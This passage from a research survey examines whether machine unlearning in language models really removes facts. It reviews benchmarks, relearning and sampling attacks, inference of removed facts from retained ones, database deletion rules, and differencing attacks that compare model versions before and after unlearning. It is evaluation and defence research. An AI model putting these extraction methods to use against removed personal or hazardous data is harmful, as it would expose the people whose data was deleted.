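which the table gives as percentages. A negative score means that the model answered better after unlearning.

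| Form | Example | Task vector, Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent, Llama-3.1-8B | PALU, Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Which country was Louis Joseph a citizen of? | 59.0 | 72.0 | 80.4 |
| Chain | On which continent was he a citizen? | 63.5 | 82.8 | 67.4 |
| Rule applied to a case | What must Harry Potter do as a Seeker? | 52.7 | 76.7 | 62.9 |
| Other name | The same fact under an alias | 39.8 | 69.1 | 82.3 |
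| Shared property | What do the owls Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 69.4 | 74.7 | 85.7 |
| Elimination | If the minister isn't Scrimgeour, who is it? | 34.9 | 33.3 | 79.8 |
| Negated consequence | Students of Dumbledore learn advanced magic and X doesn't, so what follows? | 27.6 | 88.6 | −0.9 |

(PALU flattens the model's probabilities for the likeliest words at the point where a sensitive answer would begin. The examples simplify the originals, and the owl question in the benchmark does not give away that they are owls.)

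Based on the first column of scores, if the original model answered 80% of the questions correctly, a model unlearned with the task vector method would still answer about 29% of the chained questions and 58% of those that require reasoning back from a negated consequence. Earlier benchmarks with multi-step questions mostly used chains, so they would have missed this gap.

Different unlearning methods are weak against different forms of question. Gradient ascent did best on negated consequences and worst on elimination. PALU on Qwen3-14B scored 80.4 on direct questions, which alone would suggest substantial forgetting, but the model's accuracy on negated consequences had not fallen at all. An assessor can't know in advance which form will succeed, so they have good reason to try several.

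The individual scores are harder to interpret. The example question about Dumbledore's students contains both the rule and the exception, so a model that had never heard of Dumbledore could work out that X isn't one of his students. If many questions in this form can be answered by reasoning alone, a low score partly shows that the model can still reason, and gradient ascent's 88.6 may reflect damage to the model's reasoning as well as forgetting. Running the same questions on a retrained model would settle this, but the benchmark compares each model only with its original.

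Qian and colleagues also tried to recover answers that the models no longer gave. One attack samples several answers, another repeats key words from the question, and a third stores the model's parameters less precisely, which can cancel the small changes that unlearning made. When the task vector method was used on Llama, repeated sampling recovered 32.6% of the direct answers and 44.0% of the indirect ones. None of the six methods achieved thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and good general reasoning together.

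### Leftover memory and inference

An indirect question can relate to the removed fact in two ways. In one, answering the question normally requires the removed fact as a premise. *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a developer removes the fact that Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive, and a user asks where Tesla's chief executive was born. A right answer suggests that the model retains the removed fact.

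In a test on MQuAKE with Llama-3.1-8B, the unlearning method was a version of NPO that also trained on retained facts. After unlearning, the share of facts targeted for removal that could still be extracted fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. For questions that used one of these facts as a step, the share fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. The unlearning was weak even on direct questions, and testing only those would have overstated its effect.

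Inference runs the other way, with the removed fact as the conclusion. Suppose the model also knows which school Wyatt attends. An adversary could then ask two kinds of question about the Flores family:

- "Which school does Camila's child attend?" To answer, the model needs the removed fact that Wyatt is her child.
- "Who is Camila's husband, and who are his children?" Here the adversary uses retained facts to work out the removed one.

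If the developer had erased the fact perfectly and the model couldn't reconstruct it, only the second question would still succeed. A model could therefore score perfectly on questions like Choi's even if Camila's child were still easy to infer. Most of Qian and colleagues' forms also use the removed fact as a premise or restate it, whereas Wu's and Wei's tests check for evidence that leads to it.

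A capable model asked about the school might also first infer from the facts about the husband and father that Wyatt is Camila's child, and then name his school. Or it might answer correctly because some training text mentioned the school and Camila together. A right answer about the school therefore doesn't prove that the model remembers the removed fact. To identify leftover memory with confidence, an assessor needs facts that nobody can infer from anything else.

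### Isolating memory with independent facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) builds a test from such facts. In its example, a model should forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is gone, the model's parameters should carry no information about which year is right. Many facts are easier to guess, so the paper's definition covers only those that are practically impossible to guess.

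The test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V, and make the model forget both.
3. Give the attacker T, and let him train the unlearned model on it.
4. Test the model on V.

Training on T can't teach the model anything about V. If the model can answer questions about V again after this training, the information must still have been in its parameters, and training on T only undid whatever was hiding it. An ordinary relearning attack doesn't support this conclusion, because the training material may teach the model the answers again.

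The experiments used 628 facts for T and 157 for V, and tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When unlearning had not seriously damaged other knowledge, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had on pretraining facts after the same training, so most of the information was still there.

To check that the facts were independent, they invented names with random birth years, took a model that had never learned any of them, and trained it on T. This control is a small version of the retrained baseline. The model's best accuracy on V was 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The difference is probably harmless, because chance alone can move a score by about 5.5 points with so few questions, and 31.2% was the best result they could get.

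When Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birth years and then removed them, the attack's recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that facts from a late, brief training stage are easier to remove than facts from the original training. TOFU also adds its fictitious authors in a late stage, so success on TOFU may not carry over to facts that a model learned at the start. However, they had only one dataset of this kind, and the recovery rate for RMU, the third method, was high on that one too.

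The test is designed to exclude inference. WMDP had to be filtered first because some of its questions shared information or tested general skills. According to the paper, the test can't cover a capability such as coding, where practice on half the tasks helps with the other half. A failed attack also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since each fact might be hidden in the model in a different way.

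An assessor who wants to measure inference needs facts that depend on one another, and could combine them with independent facts in one study. The independent facts, such as random birth years, would show how much the unlearning method leaves in the model's memory. Related facts about invented families, with a retrained model for comparison, would show how much an adversary can infer after perfect removal.

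### Are personal identifiers isolated facts?

The second half of such a study would be unnecessary if private data rarely had supporting facts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivUn* that personal identifiers such as email addresses are isolated from other facts. They write that forgetting France may affect what a model knows about Paris, but a phone number has no such logical connections. If they are right, tests that trace how facts imply one another measure a risk that hardly exists for this kind of data.

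Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on emails from the energy company Enron and tested 19 unlearning methods. In each case, the developer knew only some of the private records. Forgetting spread to the unknown records, which the methods affected about as much as the known ones. How much of a person's data the model forgot had almost no correlation (−0.05) with that person's position in the network of senders and recipients. But for gradient ascent, forgetting had a correlation of 0.73 with how similarly two records would change the model's parameters during training.

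This is good evidence that forgetting doesn't spread along social ties, but much weaker evidence that an adversary can't infer one record from another. The correlation measures what unlearning changes, and an adversary can use whatever remains. If a model stores two facts in unrelated parts of its parameters, removing one may not affect the other, but a reader may still be able to deduce the removed fact from the one that remains.

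Chen and colleagues' retrained model provides more direct evidence. The table shows the share of identifiers that each attack obtained when the developer knew 20% of the private records. The NPO and RMU figures are for those known records.

| Attack | Original | Retrained | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 14.53% | 0.02% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Question with a few examples in the prompt | 29.94% | 4.95% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
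| Question after training on 50 examples | 60.60% | 13.14% | 56.83% | 18.32% |

When asked directly, the retrained model revealed almost no identifiers, which supports the claim that they are isolated. But when given examples it produced about one identifier in 20, and after a little training about one in eight. One likely explanation is that company email addresses follow a pattern, so someone who has seen a few can build others from people's names. Another is that the underlying Llama model had already been trained on some of the Enron emails, which have been public for years. The retraining repeated only the last stage of training, so it couldn't remove anything the model learned earlier.

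Comparison with the retrained model also changes how the methods look. After the strongest attack, NPO's model revealed about 44 percentage points more than the retrained one, a large amount of leftover memory. RMU's model revealed 18.32%, which is only about 5 points more than the retrained one and so a much smaller failure than a baseline of zero would suggest. Even 5 points may be too high, because the attacker trained for ten passes over the examples against RMU and only three against the retrained model. But RMU also greatly reduced the model's score on ordinary questions, from 27.35 to 8.35.

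A test of inference should not recover a truly isolated fact, such as a random password, so the assessor can treat any success as leftover memory and concentrate on recovery attacks like Deeb and Roger's. The test also reveals identifiers that only seem isolated, such as an address built from a name, or a phone number when the adversary already knows most of its digits.

Much of what people want to keep private isn't an identifier. The Enron emails probably also contain clues about who was ill, looking for another job or having an affair. Deleting the one message that states such a fact may leave dozens that hint at it, and PrivUn's questions about email addresses wouldn't reveal the problem.

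## Removing supporting facts and what it costs

If an adversary can infer a removed fact from facts that remain, the developer can remove some of those too, but the model was supposed to keep them. Statistical agencies face the same trade-off whenever they hide a number in a table, and their version is simple enough to calculate exactly.

### Hiding four numbers to protect one

Suppose an agency publishes the number of people with a disease in two towns:

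| | Under 40 | 40 or over | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| South | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 25 | 40 |

The 3 is sensitive because it covers so few people. If the agency hides only that cell, a reader can calculate 20 − 17 = 3. Hiding the 17 too doesn't help, because the first column still gives 15 − 12 = 3. In a table this small, the agency has to hide all four cells. If the sensitive value is x, the other three are 20 − x, 15 − x and 5 + x. None of the four can be negative, so x could be anything from 0 to 15.

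*An Improved Formulation of the Disclosure Auditing Problem for Secondary Cell Suppression* (Daalmans and de Waal, 2010) uses "primary suppression" for hiding the sensitive cell and "secondary suppression" for hiding the others, which other statisticians call "complementary suppression". The range of values x could take also has to be wide enough. If the 12 were a 1, the first column would add up to 4, and a reader would know that x was between 0 and 4. *Producing Safe Tables*, a guide to these methods, treats a narrow range as unacceptable and recommends hiding more cells or merging categories.

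The agency gives up three harmless numbers here, and it knows exactly what this achieves because the totals are the only equations that connect the cells. A developer has neither advantage, because the facts in a model depend on one another in ways that nobody has fully listed, and removing one may damage others.

### Restoring what was inferable before

Databases are somewhere in between, because their contents are visible but the connections include rules about the world as well as sums. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for them, pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence (P2E2). Under this rule, which uses the pre-storage baseline, erasing a value should leave no way of inferring it that didn't exist when the database first received it.

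Let c be the value to erase, and let dep(c | D) be all the dependencies through which other values in the database D reveal something about c, either directly or through a chain. The rule requires

dep(c | D after erasure) ⊆ dep(c | D when c arrived)

(For this comparison, one puts c back into the later database, since a blank has no dependencies.)

In one example, Alice's record lists her area code, 949, and her city, Irvine, where the area code is always 714 or 949. Alice then asks for her area code to be deleted. If she entered her city after the area code, the database must delete the city too, because it now narrows the area code to two possibilities. If she entered the city first, it can stay, because that inference was already possible before she entered the area code.

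The same exemption applies to the Flores family. If the developer already knew that Xavier was Camila's husband and Wyatt's father when she reported that Wyatt was her child, he can erase her report and keep the other two facts, even though anyone can still infer from them what she asked him to erase. If either fact arrived after her report, he has to delete one of the two.

Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Part of the difficulty is that someone may be able to infer a deleted supporting fact from yet other facts. Chakraborty and colleagues offer an exact method that uses integer programming, and a faster one that first calculates what each deletion would really cost. Consider again the family with Wyatt's sister, Nora, and suppose that every other fact arrived after the target. The target follows from one pair of facts about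 Xavier (he is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father) and from another about Nora (she is Wyatt's sister and Camila's child). The faster method then works as follows:

1. Give a cost of 1 to each fact that no rule produces. These are the marriage, Xavier's two children and the fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister.
2. Give a cost of 2 to the fact that Nora is Camila's child, because deleting it also means deleting the marriage or the fact that Xavier is Nora's father.
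3. For each pair that leads to the target, delete the cheaper fact. In the first pair both cost 1, so either will do. In the second, delete the fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister.

Including the target, that makes three deletions. The faster method is guaranteed to find the smallest set only if no fact supports two different inferences. The marriage supports two here, but three is still the minimum because a fact from each pair must be deleted.

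Chakraborty and colleagues tested P2E2 on five databases, erasing 100 random values of each relevant attribute. The table shows the average number of extra deletions per erased value. The middle column is for a developer who ignores the order in which data arrived and deletes the smallest set possible, and the last column is for one who deletes everything connected to the value.

| Database | P2E2 | Smallest set, ignoring order | Everything connected |
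| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tweets | 0.29 | 321.1 | 837.2 |
| Tax records (synthetic) | 4.07 | 4.07 | 6.93 |
| Campus sensors | 5.43 | 1,021.8 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference reviewing | 3.78 | 74.5 | 815.0 |
| Orders and suppliers | 17.63 | 722.2 | 722.2 |

P2E2 appears to require few extra deletions, mostly because it exempts inferences that were already possible. For the tweets, the exemption reduces the extra deletions from 321 to less than one. It doesn't reduce them for the tax records, where all of a person's data arrive at once. Developers usually collect training text in bulk, so a language model is probably more like the tax records, and the middle column is the better guide to how many extra deletions it would take to block every inference. The figures in that column range from 4 to over 1,000, depending heavily on how densely the data are connected.

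The overhead of removing supporting facts also depends on which rules someone has written down. Each database had between 3 and 11 rules, and P2E2 does not protect against inferences that use any other rule. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that the law requires only reasonable measures, and that companies' data-cleaning software often already contains such rules. They leave extending the approach to trained models for later work.

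### When the extra deletions give the value away

P2E2 controls what someone can infer from the data that remain. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of extra deletions can also reveal information. In the paper's example, employee 5 asks her company to delete her salary band, B4.

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Manager | Salary band |
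| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | B4 |
| 2 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | B4 |
| 3 | Ads | Software engineer | L5 | m10 | B5 |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Reliability engineer | L4 | m12 | B4 |
| 5 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | m10 | (deleted) |

Everyone else at level L4 is in band B4, so her level reveals her salary band. Deleting her level still leaves her manager as evidence of it, since two of the manager's three other staff are at L4 and the third is at L5. Her team and title also suggest B4, because two of the three other software engineers in Ads are in that band.

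Now suppose an employee's team and title predict her salary only if she is in band B3 or above, and the company deletes them only when they are predictive. Anyone who sees the two blanks learns that her band is at least B3. With six equally likely bands, the blanks alone would raise the chance of guessing hers from 1/6 to 1/4. The company could prevent this by deleting the team and title of everyone who makes such a request, but people in the lower bands would then lose data that revealed nothing about their pay.

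The 2026 paper calls the remaining data the residual state, V, and whatever the deletion itself reveals the deletion pattern, P. It proposes to limit how far V and P together can change an adversary's belief, rather than how certain he ends up, since he may have been fairly certain from the start. Excess inferability follows the same principle. The limit can cover only the dependencies that someone has modelled, Σ, and not all those that really exist, Σ*. The paper therefore divides the leakage in two:

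Leak(V, P; Σ*) ≤ Leak(V, P; Σ) + Slack(V, P; Σ* \ Σ)

The total leakage is at most the leakage through modelled dependencies plus an allowance for leakage through unmodelled ones. This is a template for a guarantee rather than a theorem, because the paper doesn't define how to calculate either term. A company can enforce a limit on leakage through the dependencies it has modelled. For the rest, it has to justify a limit with assumptions about how complete its model is, or else report the leakage as a remaining risk.

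In the Flores family, Σ might include the rule about husbands and fathers but not the surname that Wyatt shares with Xavier. Some inferences need both. The surname suggests that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and the rule then suggests that Wyatt is Camila's child. An assessor should count such inferences as slack, because a search that uses only the modelled rules would miss them.

Chakraborty and colleagues think the most promising option is a compromise between P2E2 and deleting everything about a user. It would accept a small, stated leak in exchange for far fewer deletions. This requires giving each dependency a strength. If a list records only whether a dependency exists, a developer must either treat a weak hint as certain and delete too much, or ignore it and risk leaving several weak hints that add up to a strong one.

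### Cutting the routes in a language model

Wang and colleagues, whose search for supporting facts also looks inside the model, went on to remove what they found. They call the whole method DUMIC, for Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts, and published it in September 2026. Once the search has found the routes that support a target, three steps remain:

1. Discard the routes with facts that the tested model doesn't know.
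2. Give each remaining fact a cost equal to the model's confidence in it, and find the cheapest set that breaks every route. This is the minimum cut.
3. Unlearn that set together with the target, using any ordinary unlearning method.

Suppose the model has these confidences:

| Fact | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Camila's husband is Xavier | 0.95 |
| Camila's child is Nora | 0.90 |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier | 0.60 |
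| Wyatt's sister is Nora | 0.70 |

Every route leaves Camila through Xavier or Nora, and reaches Wyatt through one of them. Removing both of Camila's links costs 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85, and removing both of Wyatt's costs 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30. DUMIC would therefore remove Wyatt's. (A cut that included the link between Xavier and Nora would need three facts and cost more.)

Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on the same Harry Potter targets as the search. Their Unlearning Effectiveness Score averages the relative fall in the model's confidence in each route's weakest fact. A route scores 0.5 if confidence in its weakest fact falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* uses the same name for a different, judge-based score.

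The next table gives the results for NPO with added training on retained facts. "Facts" is the size of the forget set.

| Model and what was removed | Facts | Effectiveness | Local utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-31B, targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B, minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, targets only | 100 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
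| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts found | 616 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, minimum cut | 236 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut is a good compromise. It is mostly as effective as removing all the supporting facts, and it leaves local utility only about 6 percentage points lower than removing the targets alone does. On Gemma, the trade-off is much worse. Removing all the supporting facts changed the model's answers to about 24 of every 30 nearby facts. The minimum cut changed only about 5 of 30, but by this score it left the supporting routes with about 42% of their strength on average.

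Part of the difference probably comes from the search. The score covers all the routes in the reference graph, and on Gemma the unguided search found only about half as many. The cut can't be expected to break routes the search missed.

This damage hardly shows in general exam scores, so a developer who reported only MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, would have shown almost none of it. Gemma scored 0.748 on MMLU after losing all the supporting facts, compared with 0.760 before any unlearning.

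### How much of the gain is real

A larger forget set also means more training, which could weaken the routes regardless of which facts the set contains. Wang and colleagues checked this on Qwen by expanding the targets-only forget set to 236 examples, the same size as DUMIC's. With the unlearning method in the table, effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716, and DUMIC's choice of facts raised it further to 0.883. About half of DUMIC's gain therefore came from choosing supporting facts, and the rest from training on more examples. With plain NPO, the choice of facts accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. Choosing supporting facts helps with all five unlearning methods tested, but it lowers local utility every time.

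The benefit also shrinks as requests accumulate. Averaged over the five methods, DUMIC's effectiveness on Qwen was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. With one method, it fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers started with the targets that had the most routes, so the added targets had fewer, and the search may have missed more of them. That would explain some of the decline, but the decline is still a concern for a company that receives thousands of requests. By contrast, in two of the five databases that Chakraborty and colleagues tested in 2025, larger batches of requests needed fewer extra deletions, because one deletion could serve several requests.

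The effectiveness score doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the target, because the routes exclude the target itself. A broken model can also score well, because wrong answers count as successful cuts. When plain gradient ascent removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, effectiveness was a perfect 1.000, but local utility and the score on a separate reasoning test were both zero. Nobody tried to infer the targets from what remained, so the scores can't be converted into excess inferability. An assessor would still have to give the unlearned model to an adversary and count how often he names the right person.

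Local utility is also incomplete, because the nearby facts it is measured on exclude every supporting fact of the target. It therefore covers only collateral damage and leaves out the facts the developer removed on purpose. On Gemma, these were 132 true facts for the minimum cut and 539 for the full set.

This distinction affects how to interpret the trade-off on Gemma. Hiding three extra cells in a table removes only those three cells, but removing about five supporting facts per target from Gemma changed most of its answers to questions about other facts. A model retrained without those 539 facts would probably have kept far more of its knowledge of neighbouring facts. *Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence for this, since filtering out over 8% of the documents in the main phase of training caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The fall in local utility to 0.196 is therefore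 mainly due to the limitations of current unlearning methods. Better methods could reduce it, though even a perfect one would still remove the 539 facts.

### Which facts to give up

DUMIC gives higher costs to facts the model is more confident about, on the assumption that these are the most worth keeping. Confidence is convenient because the developer can measure it, but relying on it can lead to a poor choice of facts to remove. In the family example, DUMIC removes the facts that Xavier is Wyatt's father and Nora is his sister, although none of these three people made a request. Removing Camila's marriage and her link to Nora would break the same routes using only facts about Camila, which her request could reasonably cover. The developer could get this result by giving a higher cost to facts that don't involve the person making the request. P2E2 already allows a separate cost for each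 value, and a minimum cut works with any positive costs.

This stops working if a marriage register is public. The developer can then block the inference only by removing facts about other people, which the retrained baseline doesn't require.

A partial cut may also fail to protect a target, because the adversary may need only one intact route. On Gemma, the minimum cut's average score of 0.583 could mean that every route is weaker, or that many routes are gone and the rest are intact. Only the first would make most of the targets harder to infer. When routes are only suggestive, removing each one lowers the adversary's confidence, so a partial cut is easier to justify.

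Before removing any supporting facts, the assessor can measure the adversary's success with only the target removed. If the adversary does no better than the baseline, removing more facts would lose useful knowledge for no benefit. If he does much better, the developer can try the least damaging removal on a copy of the model and measure again. The removal is worth making if it eliminates most of the adversary's advantage over the baseline and the lost facts have little other use.

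Preventing the inference of hazardous knowledge can justify a larger loss of usefulness, because one successful inference might harm many people. But some of the supporting facts are much more useful to other people than others. An unusual purification step for a toxin may have few legitimate uses, and removing it could block several routes to the hazardous knowledge at once. Removing the general chemistry that explains the step would make the model less useful to students and drug researchers, and would barely slow an adversary, who can find it in any textbook.

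## Checking what the removal itself reveals

A company publishes the total pay of its legal department, which is 510,000 one month and 450,000 the next. A reader who knows that one lawyer left in between, and that nobody else's pay changed, can subtract and learn that she earned 60,000. Statisticians call this differencing. The second total is exactly what the company would have published if she had never worked there, so it meets the standard of perfect retraining, but it reveals her salary when combined with the first total.

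The same can happen with two versions of a model. Suppose a developer retrains a model without the fact that Wyatt is Camila Flores's child, and an adversary asks both versions for the child's name. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Name | Old version | Retrained version | Old ÷ retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wyatt | 0.28 | 0.16 | 1.75 |
| Noah | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Leo | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
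| Omar | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

The old version of the model gives Wyatt a slightly higher probability than the other three, and the retrained version gives him a lower probability than them. Only Wyatt's probability fell between the two versions, which suggests that the removed text named him. Each version looks safe on its own, but comparing them can reveal what was removed, just as comparing the two hospital files defeated k-anonymity.

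### The first studies of two versions

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary who queries a classifier before and after the developer removes a record, and uses the probabilities it gives to infer whether a particular record was the one removed. The measure of success is AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a removed record above one the model never saw. On a decision tree with little overfitting, an ordinary membership attack on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5, no better than guessing. The attack that used both versions had an AUC of 0.89, so almost all of the exposure came from the removal. It also worked when the developer removed several records at once or added new ones at the same time.

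Chen and colleagues call their work the first study of leakage caused by unlearning, though they mention earlier research on language model updates that also looked at deletion.

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion inference, reconstruction, and compliance in machine (un)learning*, distinguish two goals an adversary might have. In deletion inference, the adversary receives two records, knows that the developer removed exactly one of them, and has to say which. In deletion reconstruction, the adversary receives no records and has to recover all or part of the removed record. Both definitions assume perfect retraining.

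Reconstruction is harder, but it worked on several simple models. The adversary could recover virtually all the features of a removed record from a nearest-neighbour classifier if the records were spread evenly over the possible values. He could also recover a whole removed sentence from language models that only track which words follow which. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstruction for linear regression. A large language model mixes its training data far more thoroughly, so these results show that the problem exists but not how serious it is for such a model.

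### Extracting text after perfect retraining

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that invented the Flores family, provide more direct evidence in *Breaking the Gold Standard*. They trained two small language models on a collection of texts, then trained them again from the same starting point without 10% of the collection. The adversary has the parameters or output probabilities of both versions. He also knows the first half of each removed sentence and tries to produce the rest. For TOFU's invented authors, he knows the question and tries to produce the answer. The table shows how often he gets it exactly right.

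| Removed text | Model | Retrained version only | Old version only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 (7B) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 (7B) | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 (7B) | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

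In a further test on synthetic patient records, the three rates were 0%, 14% and 21%.

An assessor who tested only the retrained version would have found almost nothing in any row. The right baseline for measuring what the removal adds is the same adversary with only the old version. On the news articles, the removal more than doubled his success with Phi-1.5. With Llama 2 it added only about 5 percentage points, because he could already get most of the text from the old version. Wu and colleagues also found that the gain shrank when the original model had trained on the text for longer. Differencing therefore seems most useful for content that the old version had learned only moderately well.

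The adversary started with a large advantage, and the texts came from a late, brief stage of training, so the rates may not apply to content from a commercial model's main training. But the result shows that even a perfectly retrained model can help someone recover content its developer removed. Du and colleagues found the same when they compared model versions to identify removed texts.

### Traces in a single version

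An adversary may not need the old version of the model to find out what a developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues tested this with a procedure called FUMA in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). In their test, the developer makes a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget one question and its answer, and the adversary tries to pick that question from a list.

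Guessing at random from a list of five questions is right 20% of the time. An adversary who could only query the model picked the right question at most 22.7% of the time, while one who had the model's parameters did so 99% of the time. With 1,000 questions on the list, the adversary with the parameters was right 98% of the time. With no shortlist, that adversary searched 2,878 questions about famous people and found the right one in 90% of cases.

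The 99% figure depends partly on how the developer did the unlearning. The developer trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA), and the best attack compared these with the rest of the model. A simpler attack without this comparison was right about 40% of the time. Deepak and colleagues didn't test unlearning that changed all the parameters. They found that longer unlearning made the removed question stand out more, so a more thorough removal may be easier to detect. An adversary who could query both versions of the model but couldn't see their parameters was right 49% of the time.

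A hosted model, which people can query but not download, can reveal removals through its refusals. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) tested three unlearning methods on three language models. The adversary sees only the text of the replies and knows some questions that the developer did not remove, and uses these to infer which people or companies the removal concerned and what the removed questions were. The attack identified the right people or companies in every case and recovered up to 95% of the removed questions.

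Neither attack tries to recover the removed answer, but the question alone can be sensitive. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that refuses to discuss a particular patient in connection with HIV treatment. The refusal reveals information in the same way as the blanks in the employee database. Nothing about retraining would make a model refuse questions about Camila in particular, so retraining is safer than suppression if outsiders never see more than one version of the model.

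### People who never asked for anything

Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show this with a median in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose five colleagues earn 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000, and their employer publishes the median, 50,000. The highest earner then asks the employer to remove her data. With four salaries left, the employer publishes the lower of the two middle values, 40,000. She now knows that a colleague earns exactly 40,000, which she could not have learned from the median if she had left her data in.

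They also prove that the damage can be much greater. For one specially constructed task, an adversary who controls a small number of records and has them removed one at a time can reconstruct almost the whole dataset, even though a single release for that task can be differentially private. The proof shows only that perfect retraining can't rule out this outcome, not that ordinary models behave this way.

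*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the risk on image classifiers. The attacker is a user who gets 5% of the training data removed, then queries the model versions from before and after the removal to find out which of other people's images are still in the training data. After retraining, the attacker was right 82% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was 8 to 13 percentage points better than the same kind of attack on either version alone. The outputs hardly changed between versions for memorized images, but shifted for images the models had not been trained on.

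Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, tested how well an adversary could sort items into removed, retained and unseen. They used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed items and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 33, while the attack scored between 57 and 96 against one widely used image model, depending on the dataset and unlearning method.

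They also report that retained images became easier to recognize after unlearning, even for an older attack that uses one version at a time. On one dataset, the share it recognized rose from 72.3% to either 83.4% or 86.4% (the paper gives both figures). This evidence is weakened because the share leaves out false alarms, so it would also rise if the attack flagged more images of every kind.

Most of these models were badly overfitted. Xue's models were perfectly accurate on their training images but, in the CIFAR-10 tests, much less accurate on new ones. When neither version of the model was overfitted much, the attack by Fu and colleagues scored only 37.5 on one dataset and 41.2 on another, not far above guessing. It scored up to 73.7 on a language model, but that model was very small and had 99% accuracy on its training data and 46% on new data. Large language models usually see most of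 their training text only a few times, so the risk to a typical retained document is probably lower. A lack of overfitting offers less reassurance for removed records, since the decision tree in the 2021 study was hardly overfitted.

### Open weights and hosted services

How much of this matters depends on what outsiders can still get. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. The unlearned version then protects Camila only from people who don't have the old one. Releasing it may even make things worse if the old version barely revealed the fact and comparing the two versions makes it easy to find.

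A hosted service can take the old version offline. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes that a provider does so as soon as the new version is ready, and studies only what the new one reveals. Taking the old version offline removes most of the danger, but an adversary may have saved its answers. He can then compare the two versions only on questions he asked before the old one went offline. Someone who becomes curious about Camila after the removal has no old answers to compare, unless the provider still offers the old version under another name.

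An assessor therefore has to find out how the developer released both versions before choosing the adversary and the baseline.

| Release | What the adversary has | Baseline for what the removal adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | Parameters of both versions | The same adversary with the old parameters only |
| Hosted, with the old version available or its answers saved | Answers from both versions | The same adversary with the old answers only |
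| Hosted, with the old version retired and no answers saved | Answers from the new version | A retrained model that nobody can compare with the old one |

The last row applies to traces such as refusals. It doesn't replace the earlier baselines for what the adversary can infer from the retained facts.

### Defences and what they cost

Fu and colleagues tested three defences on a small image classifier, using retraining as the unlearning method. The results below are for CIFAR-10. An attack score of about 33 is no better than guessing.

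| Defence | Attack score | Accuracy on new images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 68.0% |
| Show only the predicted label | 53.3 | 68.0% |
| Dropout (switch off random parts of the model during training) | 43.9 | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0% |

They prefer dropout as a compromise. Differential privacy stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by about 18 to 21 percentage points. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, it lowered accuracy by 33 to 43 points. Wu's team added enough noise to training to cancel most of the advantage of having both versions of the model, but the model was then barely more useful on the retained texts than one that had never seen them. The adversary could also still use the old version by itself.

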